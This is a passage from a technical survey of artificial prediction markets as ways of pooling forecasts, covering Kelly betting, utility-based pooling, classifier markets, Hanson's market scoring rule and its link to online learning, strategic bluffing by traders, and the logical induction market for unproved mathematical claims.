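Smaller bets can keep both inaccurate bettors from going broke. Suppose the bettor who forecasts 0.3 has little wealth left, so the price is near 0.8. Full Kelly betting multiplies its wealth by 0.375 when the event occurs and by 3.5 when it does not. The average of these factors, weighted by the true probabilities, is 1.625, but the losses compound over many rounds and its wealth shrinks by about 8% per round. With λ = 0.2, the factors are 0.875 and 1.5, and its wealth grows by about 9% per round until it noticeably affects the price again.

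In simulations by Kets and colleagues with λ = 0.01, both bettors survived and the average price matched the true probability of 0.6. They prove that if two surviving bettors neither gain nor lose on average, the price must equal the true probability. They also conjecture, with support from the simulations, that the expected price approaches the true probability as λ shrinks. Smaller bets do not help if the true probability lies outside the range of the forecasts, because the component with the closest forecast ends up with all the wealth.

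Caution weakens the guarantee on log loss. The earlier proof still applies to the revised forecasts, and because the logarithm is concave, the loss of a revised forecast is at most λ times the component's own loss plus 1 − λ times the market's. Substituting this into the bound and rearranging gives

*L* ≤ *L*ᵢ + (1/λ) ln(1/*w*ᵢ).

With 100 equal components, setting λ to 0.01 raises the permitted excess from 4.6 to about 460. A smaller λ therefore slows convergence to the best component but leaves more chance to benefit from a mixture.

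The price also stays more volatile. When Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation with λ = 0.2, the price followed a weighted frequency of past outcomes instead of settling at the observed frequency. Each outcome's weight fell by 4% per round, a figure they fitted by hand. Giving recent events more weight could help when the underlying probability changes, but it adds noise when the probability is stable.

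They also suggest that each bettor learn its own λ by treating its forecast and the market price as two experts and shifting weight towards whichever does better. A bettor that starts with half its weight on each can lose at most half its wealth. They justify putting weight on the market by citing an online forecasting contest in which the plain average of all entries beat 99.7% of the participants.

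### Utility functions and pooling rules

A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) lets the designer give components other utility functions, which assign a value to each amount of wealth. Each component chooses the holdings that maximise its expected utility, and the pooled forecast is the set of prices at which supply equals demand. The designer's choice of utility function therefore determines the pooling rule.

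Suppose that two components with equal wealth forecast three outcomes. They disagree about the outer two and agree on the middle one.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second component | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Price, logarithmic utility | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Price, isoelastic utility with η = 5 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Price, exponential utility | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

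Logarithmic utility gives the wealth-weighted mean of the forecasts, which makes the middle outcome the least likely. Exponential utility, −exp(−*W*) for wealth *W*, gives their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1, which makes the middle outcome the most likely. A component with exponential utility stakes the same amount however rich it is, so wealth has no effect on prices and the market cannot learn by transferring wealth between components.

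Under isoelastic utility, (*W*^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η), a component's stake is always proportional to its wealth, so wealth still matters. The utility becomes logarithmic at η = 1, and a higher η makes the component more cautious. Kets and colleagues simulated this utility and found that, with η = 20, their two bettors did as well as when they staked 1% of the Kelly amount.

If utility is proportional to wealth and debt is forbidden, components stake everything. A and B, with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4, would produce a price of 0.5, and a single outcome would bankrupt one of them. Storkey describes the pooled forecast in this case as a weighted median.

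*Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) objects that Storkey does not specify how trading reaches the equilibrium or what the market as a whole optimises. Storkey, Millin and Geras had already proposed a price update that responds to excess demand, like the price updates for shared capacity, in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (2012). It found the equilibrium in 5 to 15 iterations in their experiments.

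They also offer another way to avoid ending up with a single winner. Each component divides its wealth equally among all the training examples and bets on them simultaneously, rather than one after another. Its new wealth is the total it wins. With logarithmic utility, this is the standard update for the weights of a mixture model, and repeating it leads to the mixture that fits the data best. In the example with forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8, if the event occurs in 60% of the training examples, their shares of the wealth approach 0.4 and 0.6. The system must have all the examples before betting starts.

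### Classifiers and specialists

*An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification* (Barbu and Lay, 2011) starts from betting functions instead of utilities. A betting function determines what fraction of its budget a component spends on each class, given the input and the prices. The system then finds the prices that conserve the total budget whichever class is correct. *Combinatorial Modelling and Learning with Prediction Markets* (Hu, 2012) treats Storkey's version as more fundamental, because a utility function explains why a component bets as it does. Betting functions are easier to compute with, and designers can choose them freely.

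In the simplest version, a component spends a constant fraction η of its budget, divided among the classes in proportion to its forecast. The price is again the wealth-weighted mean, and the budget changes to

(1 − η) × old budget + η × the full Kelly result.

Barbu and Lay present this η as a learning rate, but it is exactly the Kelly fraction λ. It is unrelated to the η in isoelastic utility. They prove that a variant of this update performs gradient ascent on the likelihood, which is the probability the market gives to the training data. With small steps and repeated passes over the data, the budgets therefore move towards the best mixture of components rather than the best single component. For betting functions that depend on the price, the result holds only approximately.

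Their main addition is the specialist, a component that bets only on some inputs and keeps its budget unchanged on the rest. In one example, they classify points in a plane as positive inside a triangle and negative outside it. The line through each side of the triangle divides the plane in two, giving six half-planes, each with its own specialist. Three of the half-planes lie outside the triangle, so their specialists are always right to predict negative. The other three contain the triangle along with many negative points, so their specialists are often wrong and end up with small budgets.

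Suppose the reliable specialists each have a wealth of 30 and the unreliable ones 3. For a point just beyond one side of the triangle, one reliable specialist bets on negative and two unreliable ones bet on positive, so the price of positive is 6/36, or about 0.17. Inside the triangle, the reliable specialists don't bet and the unreliable ones all bet on positive, so the price is 1. The market classified 2,000 test points without error, although half of its components were unreliable. If no specialist covers an input, there are no bets, and the system can report that it has no forecast.

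### Experiments from 2011 to 2018

Barbu and Lay tested their markets on 31 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of small machine-learning problems. They trained 50 decision trees on random samples of each dataset and made every leaf a specialist that bets only on inputs reaching it. The baseline was a random forest, which gives all the trees equal weight. The constant-betting market made significantly fewer errors than the forest on 22 datasets and significantly more on none. For example, the error rate fell from 16.6% to 14.1% on sonar signals and from 2.8% to 2.0% on car evaluations, but only from 43.2% to 43.1% on poker hands.

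Barbu and Lay also applied a market to finding lymph nodes in 54 CT scans. The baseline was AdaBoost, which here combined 32 weak classifiers, each of which sorted one feature into 64 ranges. They turned these ranges into 2,048 specialists and retrained their budgets. At three false alarms per scan, the detection rate rose from 79.6% to 81.2% after seven passes over the data (p = 0.028), but it fell again with much longer training.

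Storkey and colleagues tested their markets on seven UCI datasets, with 20 trees from a random forest as the components and a randomly chosen η for each. They judged forecasts by log-likelihood, which rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct classes. The isoelastic market beat the random forest on all seven datasets, and a market of neural networks did better still on three. On letter recognition, switching from logarithmic to isoelastic utility improved the forecasts more than training the wealth did. The trees were about equally good, so redistributing wealth among them helped little. They expected wealth to matter more if some of the classifiers were bad.

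*The Artificial Regression Market* (Lay and Barbu, 2018) found some support for that expectation. It extended the market from predicting classes to predicting real numbers, with a contract for every possible value. A function called a reward kernel determines the payout, and a wide kernel also pays contracts for values close to the true one. On a synthetic dataset, a market with a wide kernel reduced the mean squared error of a forest of fully grown trees by 5%. When the trees were limited to a depth of five, which left many leaves unreliable, the reduction was 28%.

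Across 23 datasets, the market with an exact kernel was significantly better than the forest on 12 and worse on 3. These counts overstate the market's advantage, because Lay and Barbu reported its lowest test error over 50 passes through the training data, which in effect tuned the number of passes on the test set. The forest has no comparable setting.

### Uses since 2025

Wealth-weighted betting has not become a standard way to combine classifiers. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, judge that artificial prediction markets are not yet a robust alternative to conventional supervised learning, partly because their performance depends heavily on settings such as liquidity and market duration. They trained trading programs on the outcomes of 402 attempts to replicate published findings, then had them trade with human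 participants on 30 further studies. The mixed markets forecast at least as well as program-only markets in most of the six fields, but not in marketing or education. Each field had only five studies, so the comparison by field is weak.

The programs in these markets resemble Barbu and Lay's specialists, since each one bets only on inputs near one training example. However, their wealth does not serve as a record of accuracy, because the researchers gave every program enough cash to last the whole experiment and used an evolutionary algorithm to train its behaviour.

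*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market of ten language-model agents that also weights forecasts by wealth. Each agent starts with $100 and carries its money through 50 questions, trading with an automated market maker (a program that always quotes a price). An agent bets only when its confidence *c* exceeds the price *p* of the answer it favours, and spends a fraction *c* − *p* of its wealth, up to a limit of 95%. The Kelly stake at a fixed price would be (*c* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), so these agents bet more cautiously than Kelly bettors.

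The agents tended to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones, far more often than if their errors were independent. This correlation limits how much any pooling rule can improve accuracy. If ten forecasts have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as accurate as the average of about 1.8 independent forecasts (10/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). Betting can move money towards the better agents, but it cannot produce the right answer when all ten favour the same wrong one.

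## Market makers, scoring rules and online learning

The clearing price described in the last section requires all the components to bet at the same time. If only two components have an estimate for some question, and both put the probability at 0.8, neither will sell below that price or buy above it. They won't trade, so the market won't reveal their shared estimate. Even two components that disagree may have reason not to trade, since one can gain only what the other loses and the other may have better information.

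The usual remedy is an automated market maker, which always quotes prices and accepts any trade at those prices. It tends to lose money to well-informed components, so the designer has to fund it. With scoring rules, the designer can cap that loss and pay only for improvements in the forecast.

### Paying for a forecast

A scoring rule pays a forecaster *s*ᵢ(*p*) if it reported the probabilities *p* and outcome *i* occurred. The rule is proper if a forecaster with beliefs *r* cannot expect more from any other report than from *r* itself:

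Σ *r*ᵢ *s*ᵢ(*r*) ≥ Σ *r*ᵢ *s*ᵢ(*p*) for every *p*.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a component maximizes its expected payment only by reporting its actual probability estimate. A rule that pays the probability reported for the actual outcome is not strictly proper. If a component's estimate for an event is 0.7, its expected payment from reporting *p* is 0.3 + 0.4*p*, so it would report 1.

The logarithmic rule gives a score of *b* ln *p*ᵢ when outcome *i* occurs, where *b* is a positive constant. Reporting the true belief *r* scores higher on average than reporting *p* by *b* Σ *r*ᵢ ln(*r*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), which is zero when *p* = *r* and positive otherwise. With *b* = 100, a component whose probability for an event is 0.7 has an expected score of −61.1 if it reports 0.7, −69.3 if it reports 0.5 and −76.5 if it reports 0.9. The designer can add a constant to make the scores positive without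 changing the incentive. Log loss is this score for *b* = 1 with the sign reversed.

The argument assumes that the forecast does not affect which outcome the system observes. This assumption fails when the system uses forecasts to choose between actions. In work on the brain, Balduzzi (2014) argues in *Cortical prediction markets* that simple model neurons optimise proper scoring rules.

Paying every component separately would mean paying repeatedly for the same information. In *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, Conitzer describes three forecasters, A, B and C. A and B have the same evidence, and C has different evidence. Either body of evidence alone supports a probability of 0.7, and together they support 0.9. Suppose the starting forecast is 0.5 and *b* = 100. If the event occurs and each forecaster is paid its improvement in score over 0.5, all three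 get 33.6, although B added nothing to what A knew.

The economist Robin Hanson's solution, the market scoring rule, keeps a single public forecast that any component may change. A component that moves the forecast from *p* to *p*′ receives *s*ᵢ(*p*′) − *s*ᵢ(*p*), the score of its own forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. If A, B and C act in that order, they receive 33.6, 0 and 25.1. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total of 58.8 depends only on the first and last forecasts.

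The order still affects the shares, because B would have earned the 33.6 if it had acted before A. Conitzer considers averaging each component's payment over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. In this example, A and B would get 15.4 each and C would get 28.0.

### Hanson's rule as a set of prices

With the logarithmic score, a market maker can run the same scheme by selling contracts. Let *q*ᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome *i* that the components hold in total. The market maker keeps track of the cost function

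*C*(*q*) = *b* ln Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*)

and charges *C*(*q* + *r*) − *C*(*q*) for a bundle *r*. The price of a very small purchase is the slope of this function,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*),

which is the softmax function that neural networks use to turn scores into probabilities. The prices are always positive and sum to 1.

For an event with two outcomes and *b* = 100, both prices start at 0.5. Raising the price of "yes" to 0.8 takes 100 ln 4, or 138.6, contracts, which cost 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2 = 91.6. If the event occurs, the contracts pay 138.6, and the buyer gains 47.0. Otherwise, the buyer loses 91.6. This gain and loss equal the scoring-rule payments, 100 ln(0.8/0.5) and 100 ln(0.2/0.5). A component that believes the event has probability 0.8 maximizes its expected gain by buying until the price reaches 0.8.

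| Price after the purchase | Contracts bought | Cost | Net gain if the event occurs | Expected gain for a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 10.1 |
| 0.7 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 219.7 | 160.9 | 58.8 | 14.8 |

The market maker's total loss is *b* times the logarithm of the last price of the actual outcome divided by its first price. The last price cannot exceed 1, so with *n* outcomes and equal starting prices, the loss stays below *b* ln *n* (69.3 in the example), however many components trade. Money is therefore not conserved among the components, but the amount added is *b* times the improvement in the forecast's log score.

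The constant *b* sets the market's liquidity. With *b* = 10, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 costs only 9.2, so one badly informed component can easily distort it. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move and raises the subsidy in proportion. It also makes a component's influence depend more on its wealth. With *b* = 100, a component that owns 20 can push the price from 0.5 to no higher than 0.59.

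### The market maker as a learning algorithm

Softmax prices also occur in a standard problem of online learning. An algorithm divides its weight among *N* experts in each round, every expert then suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm suffers the weighted average. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert. The Weighted Majority algorithm gives expert *i*, whose past losses add up to *L*ᵢ, the weight

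*w*ᵢ = exp(−η*L*ᵢ) / Σ exp(−η*L*ⱼ),

where η is the learning rate. These weights equal Hanson's prices after traders have sold *L*ᵢ contracts on each outcome *i* to a market maker with *b* = 1/η. For instance, if two experts have lost 3 and 7 in total, a learning rate of 0.1 gives weights of 0.60 and 0.40. Sales of 3 and 7 contracts to a market maker with *b* = 10 produce the same two prices.

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) extended this match to every market maker of this kind with bounded loss and gradually changing prices.

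| Market | Online learning |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Expert |
| Price | Weight |
| Contracts sold to the market maker | Losses |
| 1/*b* | Learning rate |

The experts here are the outcomes, whereas in the last section they were the components that traded. The market maker is the learner, and the trades are its training data.

Their proof turns the limit on the market maker's loss into a limit on regret. The algorithm simulates a market in which, each round, a trader sells ε times expert *i*'s loss in contracts on outcome *i*. If prices stood still during a sale, the market maker would pay out ε times the algorithm's own loss. Prices do move, but this changes the payment by at most ε²φ/2, where φ limits how fast prices respond to trades. If the market maker can never lose more than *B*, it follows that

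regret after *T* rounds ≤ *B*/ε + εφ*T*/2.

For Hanson's rule, *B* = *b* ln *N* and φ = 2/*b*. The best choice of ε gives a limit of 2√(*T* ln *N*), the known result for Weighted Majority. With 10 experts, the limit is 0.096 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.0096 per round over 100,000. The earlier limit for Kelly bettors did not grow with the number of rounds, but it relied on the special form of log loss, while the losses here are arbitrary.

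As *b* increases, one term in the limit rises and the other falls. When *b* is close to zero, the subsidy is tiny and any trade sends the price almost to 0 or 1. The learning algorithm then puts all its weight on whichever expert is ahead, which can lead to heavy losses. In Chen and Vaughan's example, two experts lose ½ and 0 in the first round, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, and the last two pairs keep alternating. The leader always loses 1 in the next round, so over 100 further rounds the algorithm loses 100 while each expert loses 50. A larger *b* makes the weights more stable but slower to respond to evidence.

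Chen and Vaughan suggest that the connection helps explain why prediction markets forecast well, but it is only part of the explanation. The guarantee covers how the market maker responds to trades, so if the components trade on bad information, the prices will reflect it.

### Other cost functions and very large outcome spaces

Hanson's cost function belongs to a larger family. Each member comes from a convex function *R* of the prices:

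*C*(*q*) = max over *p* of [ Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ − *R*(*p*) ],

and the prices are the *p* that achieves the maximum. In learning terms this is Follow the Regularized Leader, an algorithm that chooses the weights with the lowest past loss plus a penalty *R*, which prevents abrupt changes. Hanson's rule results from *R*(*p*) = *b* Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. Chen and Vaughan also show that *R* can be the expected score of an honest forecaster under a strictly proper scoring rule, so that smooth rules of this type and market makers correspond one to one. The quadratic scoring rule, for example, gives prices that rise in a straight line with purchases until one reaches 0. It corresponds to online gradient descent.

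These markets sell one contract per outcome, which becomes impractical when outcomes are combinations. Ten competitors, for example, can finish in 3,628,800 orders. A designer would rather sell a few contracts such as "A beats B", but computing their prices under Hanson's rule is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. Yahoo's Predictalot, a play-money market on a basketball tournament with 2⁶³ possible results, estimated prices by random sampling, so two quotes for the same bet could differ and traders could exploit the difference.

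Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2013), in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*, start from the contracts instead. They require that

- splitting a purchase does not change its cost;
- every contract always has a well-defined price;
- buying a bundle never lowers its price;
- no bundle guarantees a profit;
- traders can move prices to match any belief.

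They prove that a market maker meeting these conditions must use a convex cost function, and that its possible prices must be exactly the weighted averages of the contracts' payoffs. The designer then maximises over this set, which has only as many dimensions as there are contracts.

For rankings, even this set is too complicated to describe efficiently, so Abernethy and colleagues use a larger one, defined by constraints on only pairs and triples of competitors. These constraints rule out, for example, prices of 0.2 each for "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". At least one of these holds in every ranking, so a trader could buy all three for 0.6 and be sure of receiving at least 1. Prices can still be inconsistent across four or more competitors, but this does not raise the market maker's worst-case loss if the starting prices are consistent, because whoever pushed the prices out of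 line pays for the next trader's certain profit. If the set leaves out a payoff that can occur, however, the market maker's loss has no limit.

No choice of *R* removes the conflict between liquidity and subsidy. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2010) proves that the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the market's depth, a measure of how little a trade moves prices. A market maker that charges fees can partly avoid this conflict by deepening the market as trading grows. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) uses online learning to set the liquidity itself.

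### What a sequence of selfish trades optimises

In *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning*, Jinli Hu and Amos Storkey add a model of the components that make the trades, which have so far been taken as given. Each component *n* evaluates its holdings *X*ₙ with a risk measure ρₙ, which assigns lower numbers to better holdings. Adding cash *m* lowers the risk by exactly *m*. The components take turns, and each makes the trade that leaves it with the least risk after paying the market maker.

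Let *Y* be the total holdings of all components. A trade Δ costs *C*(*Y* + Δ) − *C*(*Y*), and because cash counts one for one, this cost simply adds to the component's risk. The component therefore picks the Δ that minimises ρₙ(*X*ₙ + Δ) + *C*(*Y* + Δ). These are the only terms that its trade can change in

*L* = *C*(*Y*) + Σ ρₙ(*X*ₙ),

so each trade lowers *L* or leaves it unchanged, although no component knows or cares about *L*.

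In the last section's example, A forecast 0.8 and B forecast 0.4. Now both have the exponential utility −exp(−*W*/100), which leads to a risk measure of this kind, and they trade in turn with Hanson's market maker at *b* = 100.

| Trade | Price afterwards |
|---|---|
| A buys 69 contracts | 0.667 |
| B sells 55 | 0.536 |
| A buys 27 | 0.603 |
| B sells 14 | 0.570 |

Each trade after the first halves the distance, in log odds, to the final price of 0.581. This price is the rescaled geometric mean of three forecasts: 0.8, 0.4 and the market maker's initial 0.5. Without the market maker's forecast, the mean would be 0.620. That forecast has less influence as more components join, and with ten copies each of A and B the price would settle at 0.615.

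When the risk measures and the cost function are convex, minimising *L* is the dual of the more familiar problem of finding the probabilities that minimise a sum of penalties, one for each component and one for the market maker. In the example, each penalty measures the distance from one of the three forecasts. Hu and Storkey also show how to turn a learning problem into a market, using logistic regression, a standard classification method. Each component controls one coefficient, the training loss is the cost function, and each component's risk is a penalty on the size of its coefficient. If each component takes a small improving step instead of making its best trade, the market performs coordinate descent, an existing algorithm that adjusts one coefficient at a time.

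The result requires prices that don't depend on how a trader splits its purchases, and components with fixed beliefs that consider only the current trade. It also requires that a component's purchases not depend on its wealth. This condition holds under exponential utility but excludes Kelly bettors. Components that have been right therefore gain no weight unless the designer raises their tolerance for risk.

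A steady fall in *L* does not show how soon the price will settle, and Hu and Storkey left the conditions for convergence to later work. In one simulation, ten components each saw five tosses of a biased coin and then traded in turn. *L* had levelled off by 300 trades. With 100 components, the price was still fluctuating after 500 trades, although its running average had quickly approached the pooled forecast.

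In *Convergence Analysis of Prediction Markets via Randomized Subspace Descent* (2015), Rafael Frongillo and Mark Reid treat each trade as minimising a common objective over the small set of changes open to the traders involved, who are chosen at random. This generalises coordinate descent and let them prove convergence rates for such markets.

### When a trader comes back

A component that can trade only once, has enough money and cares only about its expected gain will move the price to match its belief. It cannot change the score it pays to its predecessor, and under a proper scoring rule it maximizes its own expected score by reporting honestly. But a component that will trade again can profit from misleading the others before its next trade.

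In Conitzer's example, A sees a bit *x*, B sees an independent bit *y*, and the market forecasts whether they are equal. A's bit is 1 with probability 0.5, and B's is 1 with probability 0.51. Suppose that both bits are 1, *b* = 100, the price starts at 0.5, and traders who are certain move it to 0.99 or 0.01. If A is honest, it raises the price to 0.51. B infers that *x* = 1, so it knows the bits match and raises the price to 0.99. A earns 2.0 and B earns 66.3.

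If A instead lowers the price to 0.49, B infers that *x* = 0 and moves the price to 0.01. A then raises it to 0.99. A loses 2.0 on the first trade but gains 459.5 on the second, while B loses 389.2. The market maker pays 68.3 whether or not A bluffs, so A's extra profit comes entirely from B. The bluff works only while B assumes that A's trades reflect what A knows. If B expected A always to trade in the wrong direction, it would infer the bit correctly, so this simple bluff cannot keep working against a rival that learns.

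Whether a component can gain by bluffing depends on how its information relates to the other's. In the example, A's bit is almost worthless alone. If each component trades honestly once, with A first, A's expected earnings are about 0.02 and B's about 69.3, so each does better when the other reveals its bit first. Now suppose that each component has a noisy reading of the outcome that is correct 80% of the time, with independent errors. Expected earnings are then 19.3 for the first to trade and only 12.6 for the second, because the second reading partly repeats the first. In this case, each component does better by using its information before the other does.

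Yiling Chen, Hanson and colleagues proved a general version in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010), for risk-neutral traders who take a fixed number of turns under the logarithmic rule. Honest trading is an equilibrium if the traders' signals are independent given the outcome, like the noisy readings, but not if the signals are independent before the outcome is known, like the two bits.

A designer can remove the motive to bluff by allowing each component only one trade per question, but the market may then fail to combine what the components know. If B had to trade first, its bit would leave its forecast at exactly 0.5, so A would learn nothing from the price and could move it only to 0.51 or 0.49. In Conitzer's alternative, components report their evidence instead of a probability. The mechanism computes the combined forecast from a shared prior and pays each component for what its evidence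 added. He doubts that this is practical for people, whose evidence includes things like impressions of a candidate's staff. It is more plausible inside a learning system, where the designer can fix the form of the evidence.

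## Logical induction as a market in unproved claims

The markets in the last two sections forecast events that the system will soon observe, and their designers know in advance which outcomes exclude one another. A mathematical claim, by contrast, may take years to prove or may have no proof, and discovering that two claims conflict can take as much work as settling either one.

Suppose a program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Someone who has read the program but not run it is uncertain about the output, and only more computation, not observation of the outside world, would help. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this logical uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is even, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A reasoner that obeys the rule must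 therefore be as sure that the digit is even as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this difficulty in 1950.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, raises the same problem using programs that cooperate only if they can prove a required statement within a fixed budget. These programs can check whether they have found a proof, but they cannot treat an unproved statement as likely.

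In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a market that prices every sentence of a formal language. They see it as extending the Kelly market of Beygelzimer and colleagues from ordinary events to logical sentences.

### Shares, traders and exploitation

Time is divided into days. A theorem prover, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the deductive process, publishes a growing list of theorems. On day *n*, the list might contain every sentence that has a proof of at most *n* characters from the usual axioms of arithmetic. A share in a sentence φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise, like the contracts in the earlier markets.

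A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* is at most polynomial in *n* (*n*³ steps, for example, but not 2ⁿ). The strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. This function must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly.

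Most shares have not paid out on a given day, so the definition of profit has to count the shares a trader still holds as well as its cash. It does this using plausible worlds. A plausible world is a way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. In each plausible world, a trader's cash and shares have a definite total worth. The trader exploits the market if this worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above.

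For example, suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, a trader buys one share a day, and the prover lists the theorem on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent 4.5 and could still lose it all, because the prover has not yet ruled out that the claim is false. From day 10 the shares are worth 1 each in every plausible world, so the trader's gain is 0.5 times the number of days and grows without limit.

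A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it by making unlimited gains from a limited stake. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. The criterion relaxes the standard used in a classic argument for the laws of probability, which says that anyone who breaks those laws can be offered a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for a reasoner with limited time, since a bookmaker who knows one more logical fact than the reasoner can construct one.

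### A trader that compares a claim with its negation

Let *p* be the price of φ and *q* the price of its negation, "not φ". One simple trader buys 1 − *p* − *q* shares of each, or sells if this number is negative. At prices of 0.5 and 0.3, it buys 0.2 shares of each for 0.16 in total. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth 0.2 together and the trader gains 0.04. At prices that sum to 1.3, it sells 0.3 shares of each for 0.39 in total, owes 0.3 and gains 0.09.

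The trader's gain is always (1 − *p* − *q*)², so it never loses money. If the sum of the prices differed from 1 by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days, the trader would gain at least 0.01 each time and exploit the market. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the sum must approach 1.

This trader makes no forecast and needs no information about what φ means. In a Kelly market, by contrast, every component must state a probability for the event. A trader in a logical induction market can correct one inconsistency in the prices and ignore everything else, which Garrabrant and colleagues consider one of the main differences between their market and other ways of combining experts.

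Such a trader can profit even from claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3 cost 5 in total. Once the prover lists "φ or ψ", the twenty shares together are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

The algorithm has to withstand infinitely many traders, although it can run only finitely many on any one day. It combines them as follows.

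1. **Enumerate the traders.** The algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that produces no valid strategy within its limit makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list, and trader *k* starts on day *k*.
2. **Cap their budgets.** Each trader comes in versions with budgets *b* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A version shrinks any trade that could push its loss beyond *b* in some plausible world. If a version with a budget of 3 is already down by 2 in one such world, and its next trade could lose another 4 there, it makes only a quarter of that trade. If the uncapped trader's loss ever reaches *b*, the version stops trading.
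3. **Combine them into one trader.** The algorithm multiplies the orders of version *b* of trader *k* by 2^(−*k*−*b*) and adds everything up. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than 2 in total.
4. **Choose the prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader's order for day *n* can gain at most 2^(−*n*) in any world.

Such prices always exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Here a point of the cube is a list of prices. If *T*(*p*) is the number of shares of a sentence that the combined trader would buy at the prices *p*, the map changes that sentence's price to

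max(0, min(1, price + *T*(*p*))).

At a fixed point of the map, the combined trader either does not trade a given sentence, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0, so it cannot gain. Because the algorithm uses rational prices close to the fixed point, it allows a gain of up to 2^(−*n*).

We can illustrate this step by adding two more traders with equal weight to the previous example: an optimist that buys 0.7 − *p* shares of φ and a pessimist that buys 0.4 − *p*.

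| Price of φ | Price of "not φ" | Combined order for φ | Combined order for "not φ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | buy 0.3 | buy 0.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | sell 0.3 | none |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | none | none |

Only the prices in the last row are a fixed point. At those prices, the optimist buys 0.15 shares, the pessimist sells 0.15, and the trader that compares φ with its negation makes no trades.

If some trader could exploit the resulting prices, so could one of its capped versions. That version has a small but fixed weight in the combined trader, and the other versions can lose at most 2 in total, so the combined trader's gains would also be unlimited. But step 4 keeps those gains below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which sums to 1. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

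The proof depends on continuity, as the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5" shows. A trader that bought a share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any other price would profit whatever price the algorithm set. But if a trader's orders must change continuously with the price, there is a price between buying and selling at which it does neither, and the algorithm can choose that price. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 0.5. It gets so close that no efficient trader can profit from predicting which side of 0.5 it will fall on.

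### What follows from the criterion

The proofs share one plan: assume that the prices misbehave, and describe a trader that would exploit them.

Every price converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 0.2 per cycle. The trader's program must include the two thresholds, but it does not have to predict when the price will turn. The trader must also limit its holdings. If it bought 10 shares before selling, then 100, then 1,000, it would profit from every batch, but its possible loss would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

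The limiting prices are coherent. The price of a theorem tends to 1, since otherwise a trader could wait for the prover to list it and then buy a share every day. The price of a refutable sentence tends to 0 for the same reason. If the axioms prove that φ and ψ cannot both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that prices that meet these conditions form a probability distribution over all consistent completions of the theory.

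Pricing theorems correctly in the limit is easy, since a program could price every sentence at 0 and change the price to 1 when a proof appeared. The more valuable results concern prices before a proof appears. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove that it always does. For each *n*, the claim that it does so on input *n* can be proved by running the program, but the run may take far more than *n* days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the *n*th claim on day *n* still approaches 1 as *n* grows. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are.

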